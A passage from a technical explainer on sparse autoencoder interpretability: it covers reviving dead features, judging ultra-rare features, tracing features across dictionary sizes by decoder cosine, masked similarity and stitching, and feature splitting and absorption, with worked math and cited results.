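Reviving a dead feature is difficult because a silent feature has no effect on the reconstruction, so the ordinary loss provides no gradient for improving it. Resampling gets around this by giving the feature new weights. Bricken and colleagues did it as follows:

1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, they listed the features that had not fired for 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activation vectors.
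2. They measured the loss on 819,200 inputs and drew one input for each dead feature, with a probability proportional to the square of the loss. An input with three times the loss had nine times the chance.
3. They set the feature's decoder vector to that input, rescaled to length 1. They pointed the encoder vector the same way, made it 20% as long as the average live feature's, and set the bias to zero.
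4. They reset the optimizer's record of past updates for these weights.

The new feature starts out representing something the dictionary reconstructs badly, and its short encoder vector keeps it from disrupting the other features. Resampling still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and doing it too often made training diverge. Some researchers still use it. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version that picks the worst-reconstructed input in the current batch and does not resample when more than 80% of features are dead.

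For top-k dictionaries, Gao and colleagues introduced an auxiliary loss instead. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the part of the activation vector that the live features failed to reconstruct, and let $\hat{e}$ be an approximation of it that uses only the most strongly responding dead features. The training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

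where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. A feature counts as dead here if it has been silent for a set number of tokens. The extra term trains dead features to fill in what is missing, until some respond strongly enough to enter the top $k$. It doesn't have to run all the time: *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) adds it only periodically.

The auxiliary loss can't directly revive a feature whose value before the top-k rule is negative on every input, because the ReLU sets that value to zero and removes the gradient. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that many features are in this state before training begins. They write $\mu$ for the mean activation vector and split the feature's initial response into a constant and a part that varies with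 the input:

$$e_i \cdot x = e_i \cdot \mu + e_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

If the mean of the inputs is large compared with the variation around it, a feature whose random starting direction points away from the mean gets a negative value on every input, so it starts out dead. Let $\gamma$ be the length of the mean vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. The predicted share of such features is $\Phi(-C/\gamma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 inputs. The formula predicts that one feature in 100,000 starts out dead at $\gamma = 1$ and about a third do at $\gamma = 10$. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the measured share.

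Subtracting the mean before training removes the constant. On the protein model AlphaFold3, this reduced the share of features dead at the start, from all causes, from 98% to under 5%. On ESM3, another protein model, a dictionary of 2,048 features trained this way captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while one with 8,192 features trained without mean subtraction captured 73. The larger dictionary therefore had dead features even though there were more concepts in ESM3 left to find.

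### How common dead features are

Simon and colleagues trained dictionaries with no dead features for every language model they tried, while on many protein and vision models most features stayed dead even with the best settings. But the share of dead features varies widely across published dictionaries for language models, because it depends on the layer, the dictionary size and the training method.

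Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found that dead features were most common in the Llama Scope dictionaries trained on the outputs of attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. These outputs effectively use only about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% at the other sites, so many features that start in random directions point mostly where the activations hardly vary. For new dictionaries, Wang and colleagues started the features within the directions that vary most and used an optimizer that doesn't update a feature's weights while it is silent.

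*Aligned Training* (2026) constrains the autoencoder's weights during training, which keeps features from becoming silent. The table compares these methods with standard training and with the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet.

| Source | Dictionary | Features | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | 2% |
| | Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,194,304 | 35% |
| | Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 | 65% |
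| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B attention output, standard | 1 million | 87% |
| | The same, with the new start and optimizer | 1 million | Under 1% |
| *Aligned Training* | Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, standard ReLU | 4,096 | About 20% |
| | The same, with aligned training | 4,096 | Near 0 |

*Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B*, a recent and relatively small dictionary on Hugging Face, has no dead features among its 16,384.

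About 2.7 million features are live in the middle Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary and about 12 million in the largest, so making the dictionary eight times larger gave a little over four times as many live features. The 12 million is probably an undercount, because a working feature with a density of $10^{-7}$ has a 37% chance of never firing on the 10 million tokens that Templeton and colleagues sampled.

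A low dead count doesn't prove that a dictionary is good either. Nanda's dictionary had no dead features, but more than half of it was the uninterpretable cluster. Wang and colleagues found that, at their largest sizes, the auxiliary loss left fewer dead features than their starting method alone but gave worse reconstruction. The revived features fired but contributed little. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data, reports a similar problem in dictionaries with a low L0. Many features counted as dead did fire occasionally, even with the auxiliary loss. The paper interprets this as a sign that training had settled on a poor solution.

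### The case against discarding whatever is rare

A concept's frequency in a corpus is a poor guide to its importance. The X-ray feature for a raised hemidiaphragm, for example, fires rarely but has an accurate label. More generally, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) found in *Gemma Scope 2* that less frequent features in their dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 language models tend to have slightly better label scores. This trend covers ordinary densities and doesn't show that the rarest features are meaningful. A feature with a density of $10^{-7}$ would fire only about five times in the 51 million tokens they used to measure density.

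Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, argue that ordinary dictionaries miss rare concepts that matter in particular fields. They continue training a general dictionary on text from one field, where that field's concepts are much more frequent. They find this text by searching a large general corpus for passages similar to a few examples. For physics, they started with 9,200 tokens and retrieved 13.9 million. The resulting dictionary's features covered more of the rare physics vocabulary than those of a dictionary trained further on general text.

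They also tested whether such a dictionary is more useful. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier relied heavily on gender. They then removed the features most responsible for this and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Before the removal, its accuracy on the worst of these four groups was 24.4%. To measure the effect of missing features, they repeated the test with only 4,096 of the original 32,768 features.

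| Worst-group accuracy | General dictionary | Specialized dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Full dictionary, features removed | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| Full dictionary, classifier then retrained | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| 4,096 features, features removed | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| 4,096 features, classifier then retrained | 57.1% | 88.5% |

With the full dictionary, specialization gave a 12.5-point advantage, but retraining the classifier reduced it to half a point. With the smaller dictionary, the advantage was about 30 points both before and after retraining. Missing features can therefore cause losses that retraining the classifier doesn't repair. The specialized dictionary had 908 features active above a small threshold, compared with 602 for the general one.

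These results are weaker evidence about ultra-rare features, because gender is not a rare concept and Muhamed and colleagues cut the dictionary to its first 4,096 features regardless of density. The experiment shows that a general dictionary can lack features a task needs, but it doesn't test whether the dictionary's ultra-rare features would supply them. An analyst who cares about one field may do better to train a specialized dictionary than to search through the rarest features of a general one.

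Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss so that rare, badly reconstructed inputs count for more. They replaced the average of the losses $L_j$ over $N$ inputs with

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{tL_j}\right)$$

For example, if 99 inputs have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5, the ordinary average is 1.04. With $t = 2$ the new loss is 2.71, and it approaches 5 as $t$ grows. On physics text, dictionaries specialized with a large $t$ had better label scores than those specialized with the ordinary loss, which scored no better than the general baseline. The large-$t$ features also fired more broadly, so their scores may be better partly because they are less specific.

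### Testing a suspicious feature

Analysts can start with checks that use only counts and weights, and read passages only for the features that remain in doubt.

1. Plot the densities of the whole dictionary. A feature at the lower edge of the main hump is probably an ordinary feature for a less common concept, while one in a separate cluster far to the left is more likely to be an artifact. If the feature never fired on $N$ tokens, record it as dead on that sample, with a density probably below $3/N$.
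2. Compute the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors. A value near zero suggests an artifact. A value near 1 is reassuring only if the two vectors started out unrelated. In Gemma Scope 2, each encoder vector starts as a copy of its decoder vector at length 1, so a feature that training never changed would also have a dot product of 1.
3. Compare its encoder direction with the average direction of the ultra-rare features. In Nanda's dictionary, more than 97% of the cluster had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that average.
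4. Look at the tokens where it fires and count how many other ultra-rare features fire there too. A feature for a rare concept may have a few close relatives, but it shouldn't fire together with most of the cluster.
5. Collect at least 20 examples, preferably from 20 different documents. Bricken and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 20 from automatic labeling.
6. Write a label from half of the examples and test it on the other half, mixed with silent passages on similar subjects.
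7. Remove the feature on the tokens where it fires and measure the reconstruction error again. If the error hardly changes, the feature was contributing little, whatever its label.

Collecting the examples is the expensive step. At a density of $10^{-7}$, the expected number of tokens is

$$\frac{20}{10^{-7}} = 200 \text{ million}$$

A feature with a firing density of $10^{-7}$ takes 200 million tokens on average to fire 20 times. Because firings vary by chance, a 95% probability of getting at least 20 takes about 280 million tokens, even if the firings are independent. At a density of $10^{-5}$, the average is 2 million tokens.

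A targeted corpus can greatly reduce the amount of text needed to find examples. The analyst can use the first few firings as search queries, as Muhamed and colleagues did with five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens of related text. If the concept is 1,000 times more common in the retrieved text, about 200,000 tokens should contain 20 examples. The label still needs a check on general text, because false alarms are hard to spot in a corpus full of the concept. If the feature doesn't fire in the retrieved text, the first few firings may have been accidental, or the search may have matched the wrong aspect of them.

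With text-embedding models, the number of documents limits which rare features can be tested. O'Neill and colleagues' collection of 153,000 machine-learning abstracts can supply 20 examples of a feature only if its density is at least 0.013%, so testing rarer features would require more abstracts.

An analyst can reasonably discard a feature that shares the cluster's encoder direction, fires together with the cluster and barely affects reconstruction. A feature whose label predicts its firing on new documents should stay, however rare it is. The rest are best listed as undecided, with the sample size noted, so that an analyst with a larger or more specialized corpus can retest them.

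## Tracing features from small dictionaries to large ones

Researchers often train several dictionaries of different sizes on the same layer of a model. Each run starts from its own random weights, so feature 45 in one dictionary doesn't correspond to feature 45 in another. To trace a feature to a larger dictionary, an analyst has to compare it with all the features there. Some researchers compare the directions that features add to the reconstruction, and others compare the tokens on which features fire.

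### Comparing decoder directions

Let $d_i$ be the decoder direction of feature $i$ in the small dictionary and $u_j$ the decoder direction of feature $j$ in the large one. Their cosine similarity is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{d_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\, \lVert u_j \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between two feature directions is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. Directions from the two dictionaries can be compared because both dictionaries reconstruct the same activation vectors. The comparison uses only the weights, so it needs no text and little compute.

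O'Neill and colleagues start from the larger dictionary and find the most similar feature in the smaller one. This gives each feature in the larger dictionary a likely ancestor, and features that share an ancestor may have split from it. Starting from the smaller dictionary instead shows whether a feature persists in the larger one. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) does this for a model of molecules and reports that, in early layers, over 80% of features have a counterpart in the larger dictionary with a cosine similarity above 0.9. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) studies text-embedding models and reports that about 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match above 0.7 in each of five larger dictionaries. Its method allows each feature only one partner, so it measures persistence and can't show splits.

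Decoder cosine doesn't measure when features fire. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two features can have a decoder cosine of 1 and never fire on the same input. For example, one feature could fire only on letters and the other only on digits, while both have the same decoder direction.

It can also miss a feature that splits many ways at once. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, describe a weekday feature in a GPT-2 dictionary of 768 features. In a dictionary of 49,152, it has split into separate features for Monday, Tuesday and so on, and its direction is close to the average of theirs. If $k$ features have a cosine of $\rho$ with one another, the cosine of each with their average is

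$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

With seven day features and $\rho = 0.4$, this is 0.70. With $\rho = 0.2$ it is only 0.56, so a search with a threshold of 0.7 would find no link between the weekday feature and any of the days. Tracing through intermediate sizes helps because features then split into fewer pieces at each step.

### Comparing activations

Bricken and colleagues compare when features fire, using a masked cosine similarity. For each pair, they compute the cosine between the two features' activations on only those tokens where one of them fires. They repeat this on the tokens where the other fires and keep the larger value. If $f_i$ and $g_j$ are the activations in the small and large dictionaries, this is

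$$m_{ij} = \max\left(\frac{\sum_x f_i(x)\,g_j(x)}{\lVert f_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert_{f_i>0}},\;\; \frac{\sum_x f_i(x)\,g_j(x)}{\lVert f_i\rVert_{g_j>0}\,\lVert g_j\rVert}\right)$$

Here $\lVert f_i\rVert$ is the square root of the feature's summed squared activations over the sample, and a subscript restricts the sum to tokens where the feature it names fires. The two numerators are equal because the product is zero on any token where either feature does not fire.

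The mask matters because a successor usually fires on only some of its ancestor's tokens. Suppose a feature splits into pieces that each copy its activation on part of the text. Suvorikova and colleagues show that without a mask, each piece's similarity to the original is the square root of its share of the original's summed squared activations. For 11 equal pieces, this is 0.30, which looks like a weak match. With the mask, every piece has a similarity of 1 because it is identical to the original on the tokens where it fires.

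Bricken and colleagues link two features when the masked similarity is above about 0.4. They chose this value to keep the graph small enough to draw while still showing some of the splitting, so it isn't a test of whether two features mean the same thing.

Masked similarity has blind spots too:

- It ignores direction. Suvorikova and colleagues also prove the reverse of their result about decoders: features can have identical activation patterns and perpendicular decoder directions.
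- Dense features look related to almost everything. If one feature has the same activation on every token, its masked similarity to any other feature is that feature's mean activation divided by its root-mean-square activation, counting only tokens where it fires. This is 0.71 even when the standard deviation is as large as the mean.
- A feature that fires once, on a token where the other feature also fires, gets a perfect score by accident. Bricken and colleagues left the ultralow density cluster out of this analysis.

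Researchers may need to find some splits by hand. The smallest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues has many features that each fire on a single token, such as a word-initial "P", in every context. Larger dictionaries have many "P" features for different contexts, but the researchers found these by manual inspection rather than with the similarity measure.

Decoder cosine and activation similarity mostly agree for close matches. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared the two measures on GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 features. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, one measure explained 87% of the variance in the other. It is therefore reasonable to search for links with decoder cosine and check them with activations. However, this result comes from one pair of small dictionaries and provides little evidence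 about pairs with a cosine below 0.5.

### From one base64 feature to three

Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary, with 512 features, has one feature for base64, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. Their 4,096-feature dictionary has three base64 features, which together cover about the same tokens, and their 16,384-feature dictionary has many more.

Two of the three were easy to explain, since one fires mostly on letters and the other mostly on digits. They predict nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit feature gives much less weight to further digits. Bricken and colleagues trace this to the tokenizer, which would have merged two neighboring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is a sign that the next character isn't a digit, even in a random string.

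The third feature had no obvious rule. The first clue was its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. This suggested that the feature fires on base64 strings that encode ordinary ASCII text rather than images or other binary data.

To test this, the researchers decoded the top examples of all three features. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, so decoding gives nonsense unless it starts at the beginning of a four-character group. For each example, they chose the substring that decoded to the most printable characters. The third feature's examples contained readable text, while none of the top examples for the letter and digit features did. This selection could make any string look more readable than it is. The comparison is still fair because they treated all three features the same way, but it covers only the strongest activations.

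An analyst who knew only the small dictionary would have correctly labeled the feature "base64", but would not have learned that the language model distinguishes encoded text from other encoded data.

Templeton and colleagues found a similar progression in Claude 3 Sonnet. A San Francisco feature in the dictionary with 1 million features splits into two features in the one with 4 million and 11 in the one with 34 million. The number of live features grows about elevenfold from the smallest dictionary to the largest, from 1.03 million to roughly 12 million, so this family grew in proportion to the dictionary. The two larger dictionaries also have a group of earthquake features in the same region. None of the nearby features in the smallest dictionary seem related to them, so they don't appear to come from a split.

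### Why the links form a graph

If every feature in a large dictionary had exactly one ancestor, the links across sizes would form a tree. Linking each feature only to its most similar ancestor always produces a tree, whether or not the features are organized that way. Keeping every link above a similarity threshold shows that some features have several ancestors.

Bricken and colleagues traced features for technical writing across dictionaries of different sizes. Their smallest dictionary has three such features, including one for "the" in mathematical prose, which promotes generic continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem". Larger dictionaries have separate features for different topics. A machine-learning version promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and an abstract-algebra version promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". Larger dictionaries also separate "the" from "a", since different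 nouns tend to follow each word. A feature can be specific to both a topic and a word, and some features in the larger dictionaries link back to more than one feature in a smaller one.

Leask and colleagues illustrate this with colored shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colors and three for shapes, while a larger one has nine features for the combinations. The "blue square" feature then descends from both "blue" and "square". If those two directions are perpendicular and contribute equally, the cosine of "blue square" with each is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. In GPT-2 dictionaries, they found features with high cosines to several features in a smaller dictionary. Their meta-SAEs, which break decoder directions into sparse parts, also suggest that such combinations are common.

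The cosine threshold limits how many ancestors a search can find. A direction's squared cosines with a set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so a feature can have at most two perpendicular ancestors with cosines above 0.7, but up to six with cosines above 0.4. A feature that combines three perpendicular ancestors equally has a cosine of 0.58 with each. A search with a threshold of 0.7 would find none of them, even though the feature is entirely a combination of directions already in the small dictionary.

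Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, raise the same objection to trees within a single dictionary, where giving a child feature only one parent can leave out part of what it represents. Across dictionaries of different sizes, this means one feature can belong to two families, so an analyst who assigns it to the nearest ancestor should keep a record of its other ancestors.

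### Testing links by stitching

Similarity measures can't show whether a feature in the larger dictionary adds information that the smaller one lacked. Leask and colleagues tested this directly with SAE stitching, which moves features from one dictionary into another. They used eight GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 features, and two Gemma 2 2B dictionaries with 16,384 and 32,768.

The basic test works on one feature at a time:

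1. Reconstruct a sample of activation vectors with the small dictionary and record the mean squared error.
2. Take a feature from the large dictionary, with its own encoder and decoder weights, and add its contribution $g_j(x)\,u_j$ to each reconstruction.
3. Measure the error again. If it falls, the feature supplied something that was missing. If it rises, the small dictionary already represented the same information, and the reconstruction now counts it twice.

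The algebra shows what the test measures. Let $r = x - \hat{x}$ be the part of the activation vector that the small dictionary fails to reconstruct, and let $u_j$ have length 1. After the insertion, the squared error is

$$\lVert r - g_j u_j \rVert^2 = \lVert r \rVert^2 - 2\,g_j\,(r \cdot u_j) + g_j^2$$

The average error falls only if the average of $g_j\,(r \cdot u_j)$ is more than half the average of $g_j^2$, which means the small dictionary must have left out more than half of what the feature adds.

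Testing every combination of features would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues use decoder cosine as a shortcut. They call a feature in the large dictionary novel if its highest cosine with any feature in the small one is below a threshold, and a reconstruction feature if that cosine is above the threshold. They used exploratory plots to set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope.

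A simple model could explain the first threshold. Suppose one feature in the small dictionary has a cosine of $c$ with the inserted feature and fires on the same tokens with the best possible strength. It already supplies a share $c^2$ of the inserted feature's contribution, so the insertion helps only if $c^2$ is below one half, or $c$ is below 0.71. If $k$ perpendicular features supply equal shares, the threshold is $c = 1/\sqrt{2k}$, which is 0.41 for three features. The lower threshold for Gemma Scope may therefore mean that several features in the smaller dictionary typically each supply part of the inserted feature's contribution. Leask and colleagues don't test this explanation.

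Bussmann and Leask give the full counts for inserting each feature of the 1,536-feature GPT-2 dictionary into the one with 768:

| Highest decoder cosine | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or below (novel) | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 (reconstruction) | 281 | 598 |

The threshold correctly predicts whether a feature raises or lowers the error for 80% of features, compared with 59% for always predicting that the error falls. Novel features lower the error 96% of the time, but reconstruction features raise it only 68% of the time. The threshold therefore misses 281 of the 909 features that improve the reconstruction. Some of these may help because the L1 penalty makes activations in the small dictionary too low, and counting the same information twice partly corrects this.

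One of the novel features fires on "make sure". The most similar features in the small dictionary are one for words like "suggest" and "note", with a cosine of 0.35, and two for "surely" and "protect", both at about 0.30. On tokens where the "make sure" feature fires, the small dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the large dictionary's error is 0.29 higher. The average over all 657 novel features shows a similar pattern.

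Adding all 657 novel features lowers the small dictionary's error by almost 10%. The complete 1,536-feature dictionary has an error 18% lower than the small one's, so the novel features account for roughly half of the improvement. They also raise L0, the number of features active on each token, and a higher L0 usually means a lower error. Bussmann and Leask built a stitched dictionary of about 40,000 features that reconstructed better than an ordinary one with 98,304, but its L0 was also much higher. For this reason, a commenter on their post recommends always judging error and L0 together.

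Inserting reconstruction features without removing anything counts the same information twice, so Leask and colleagues swap them in groups. They link each feature in the small dictionary to every feature in the large one whose decoder cosine similarity with it is above the threshold. Features that can be reached from one another by following links form a connected group. For each group, they remove the members from the small dictionary and insert the members from the large one. A simple split gives a group with one feature from the small dictionary and two or more from the large one, while a merge can join several features from the small dictionary into one group.

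Leask and colleagues set the decoder's constant offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ to the average of the two dictionaries' offsets, weighted by how many features come from each. This choice matters little because the offsets are nearly identical across dictionary sizes.

Leask and colleagues could move gradually from the 768-feature dictionary to the 12,288-feature one, through three sizes in between, by adding the novel features and then swapping the groups. Swaps almost always lowered L0, but their effect on the error is less clear. Most individual swaps raised the error, yet they report that swapping lowered it on average along the full path. The order may matter, since the novel features were already in place on the full path. Either way, swapping mainly makes the description sparser, and most of the new information comes from the novel features.

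### Which concepts gain a feature

Stitching shows that larger dictionaries represent things that smaller ones miss. Templeton and colleagues investigated which concepts these are, using chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In each category, they chose 100 to 200 concepts with unambiguous one-word names and estimated how often each name appears in text similar to the training data.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" looked for a concept's feature by giving Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt that named the concept and taking the five features with the highest activations on the last token. Claude labeled each feature, and a person judged whether any label singled out the concept. The label "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" didn't count as a Feynman feature, but "especially Richard Feynman" just barely did.

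Common concepts almost always had a feature, and rare ones usually didn't. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature was similar across the four categories, and in all three dictionaries it was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. Multiplying the frequencies by each dictionary's number of live features made the three curves nearly coincide.

For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live features, the rule gives

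$$\frac{1}{12{,}000{,}000} \approx 8.3 \times 10^{-8}$$

This is one mention in 12 million tokens, or about 83 in a billion. The same calculation for all three dictionaries gives:

| Dictionary size | Live features | Mentions per billion tokens for a roughly even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.03 million | 970 |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | 370 |
| 34 million | 12 million | 83 |

A city with 200 mentions per billion tokens would probably have its own feature only in the largest dictionary. The threshold depends on the number of live features rather than the dictionary size. An analyst who used all 34 million features would put the threshold at 30 mentions per billion and wrongly expect a feature for a city with 50.

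Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule is related to Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/n$. If a dictionary gives features to concepts roughly in order of frequency, the rarest concept it covers should have a frequency inversely proportional to the number of live features. Peng and colleagues derive a similar ordering from a theory in which larger dictionaries recover more of the most frequent features. In their tests on text-embedding models, more frequent features were more likely to persist across dictionary sizes.

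The study can't show whether a concept has to be frequent in the autoencoders' training text or in Claude's to get its own feature, because the two texts were very similar. Even in the largest dictionary, the researchers found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though Claude 3 Sonnet can list them all. A concept without its own feature may still be represented in the reconstruction, since features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

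Larger dictionaries are also more likely to contain a feature that matches a concept by chance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that, on vision models, even an untrained autoencoder matches known concepts better as its dictionary grows from 128 to 4,096 features. This is less of a problem for the Claude study because people checked the labels, but studies that measure coverage with an automatic score should include an untrained dictionary as a control.

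### Using the trace

An analyst can use the links to build candidate families that span several dictionary sizes. Each family starts from a feature in the small dictionary, whose label provisionally applies to its successors. The analyst can then ask the narrower question of how the successors differ, which was the useful step with the three base64 features. The families are still only candidates, because a link doesn't show that the successors cover everything the original did, and a broad feature that survives may have lost some of its cases to a narrower one, which is called absorption.

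The threshold was 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma Scope, so it needs checking for each new pair of dictionaries. Inserting a few hundred randomly chosen features into the smaller dictionary is enough to see roughly where the error stops falling and starts to rise.

Features with no ancestor go on a separate list, because no earlier label applies to them. In the GPT-2 example, doubling the dictionary put 657 of 1,536 features (43%) on this list. Some of these reflect differences between training runs rather than the larger size. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size, about 6% of features had no match above 0.7. At that rate, roughly 90 of the 657 would have been on the list even if the dictionary had not grown. Rare features are probably more prone to this. *Position* (2025) found that features that fired less often were less likely to reappear in another training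 run, and that this relationship was strongest in the largest dictionaries.

A second search with a lower threshold is worth running before the analyst reads the list. A feature with three ancestors at around 0.55 is more likely a combination of known features than a new one, and it can join their families provisionally. The analyst can then compare the two dictionaries' errors on the tokens where each remaining feature fires, as Bussmann and Leask did for "make sure". Features for which the small dictionary has much larger errors should come first, since they are the most likely to represent something it missed.

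## Why features split, and whether the pieces belong together

Tracing features across dictionary sizes gives candidate families, but features that split from the same original may have little in common. One label may not cover them all, depending on why the original split, and researchers disagree about the cause. A larger dictionary may separate finer concepts that the model already distinguishes, or it may combine simpler ones. A specific feature may take over some of a general feature's cases, or training may cut one multidimensional feature into slices. According to a 2026 theory, broad features lost in this way should return once the dictionary is large enough.

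### A finer set of true features

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues suggested that a language model might have a fixed set of "true features", more numerous and more specific than those in their dictionaries. A small dictionary would summarize this set coarsely, and a larger one could separate features that the small one had merged. The three base64 features would belong together because their directions in the model are similar, and the label "base64" would describe all three accurately.

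Leask and colleagues argue that such a set would have to be unique and complete, and that its features could not be broken into smaller parts. Their stitching experiments showed that small dictionaries are incomplete, which is compatible with the conjecture. Their evidence against it is that features in large dictionaries can often be broken into smaller parts.

Splitting may also have no natural end. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies the best possible dictionary under an L1 penalty. Suppose two features fire on the same input with activations $a$ and $b$. Their decoder vectors have length 1, so their combined contribution is a vector of length at most $a + b$. Replacing both with one feature that points along this vector would give the same reconstruction at a lower penalty. With unlimited features, an optimal dictionary can therefore have a separate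 feature for each ray, meaning all the inputs that lie in one direction from the decoder's offset.

Real dictionaries are far from this limit. The proof applies to dictionaries with at least $N(N+1)/2$ features for $N$ inputs, or about 500 billion for a million inputs. But it shows that nothing built into the L1 objective stops features from splitting when the dictionary reaches a set of true features.

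### Combinations of simpler features

The colored shapes from the previous section show how splitting can produce features for combinations. The larger dictionary's nine combined features contain no more information than the smaller dictionary's six simple ones, but a blue square activates one feature instead of two. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and each have an activation of 1, the sum of activations falls from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. This reduction doesn't require any special connection between blueness and squareness, so a "blue square" feature isn't evidence that the model treats blue squares as a unit.

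Features for common combinations of concepts can also take the place of features for rarer single concepts. Suppose that all concepts have mutually perpendicular directions and a strength of 1, and that the L1 penalty has weight 0.1. Giving a common pair its own feature lowers the loss by 0.056 each time the pair appears, while giving a feature to a concept that the dictionary lacks lowers it by 0.90 each time that concept appears. Using a spare feature for the pair would therefore reduce the average loss more if the pair is more than about 16 times as common as the missing concept.

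Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in a real dictionary, a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 with 49,152 features. They trained a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of those features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction.

The parts of a feature are often easy to interpret. The direction of an "Einstein" feature breaks into parts for scientists, Germany, famous people, electricity, astronomy and words that start with a capital E. A rugby feature has parts for sports, Ireland and words that start with R. To check this, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature's own label from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, while guessing would be right 20% of the time.

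This test is fairly easy, because the four wrong options came from random features and matching the topic would often be enough to find the right one. The meta-SAE also explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Much of what makes the "Einstein" direction distinctive may lie in the remaining 45%, so the feature isn't simply the sum of its listed parts.

The parts resemble the features of an ordinary GPT-2 dictionary with 3,072 features, which suggests that they are more than inventions of the second autoencoder. Reconstruction also became only slightly worse when the researchers replaced each part with the most similar ordinary feature and retrained the encoder.

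If a feature combines several properties, it belongs to several families. An "Einstein" feature fits with the scientists, the Germans and the words that start with E, and each of those labels describes it correctly but incompletely.

### When a specific feature silences a general one

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a more serious problem for labels, which they call feature absorption. A feature seems to represent a general concept, such as words that start with S, but does not fire on some of those words. A more specific feature, such as one for the word "short", fires instead and supplies the general concept's direction.

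The L1 penalty rewards absorption whenever one concept implies another. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for what is specific to "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. Most S words have the activation vector $p$, and "short" has $p + c$. Chanin and colleagues consider a range of solutions that depend on a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

- The parent feature adds $p$ when it fires. Its encoder direction is $p - \delta c$, so its activation is 1 on most S words and $1 - \delta$ on "short".
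- The child feature has the encoder direction $c$, so it fires only on "short", with an activation of 1. It adds $c + \delta p$.

On "short", the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every value of $\delta$, but the activations add up to $2 - \delta$. So the penalty is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the parent does not fire on "short".

In the proof, the child's decoder vector grows longer as $\delta$ rises, which many dictionaries don't allow. If decoder vectors must have length 1, the child's activation must rise to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the total is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This still falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41, so the conclusion holds, but the reduction is smaller.

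Chanin and colleagues then trained small autoencoders on artificial data with four concepts. When the concepts appeared independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one concept (the child) appeared only alongside another (the parent), it learned the absorbed solution, in which the parent feature doesn't fire when the child is present. Less regular data led to partial absorption, in which the parent feature fires weakly instead. On a typical example with both concepts present, the parent feature's activation was 0.22 when the parent concept varied in strength, and 0.67 when 5% of the child's appearances came without the parent.

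Batch top-k dictionaries also showed absorption, although they have no L1 penalty. Under a top-k rule, using one feature instead of two to represent "short" leaves room for another feature elsewhere, which improves the reconstruction.

### Measuring absorption with first letters

A test on a real language model needs a concept with known correct answers. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model a few examples of words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and took the activations at that word. They then measured absorption as follows:

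1. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the first letter from the activations. It served as the reference for what information was present.
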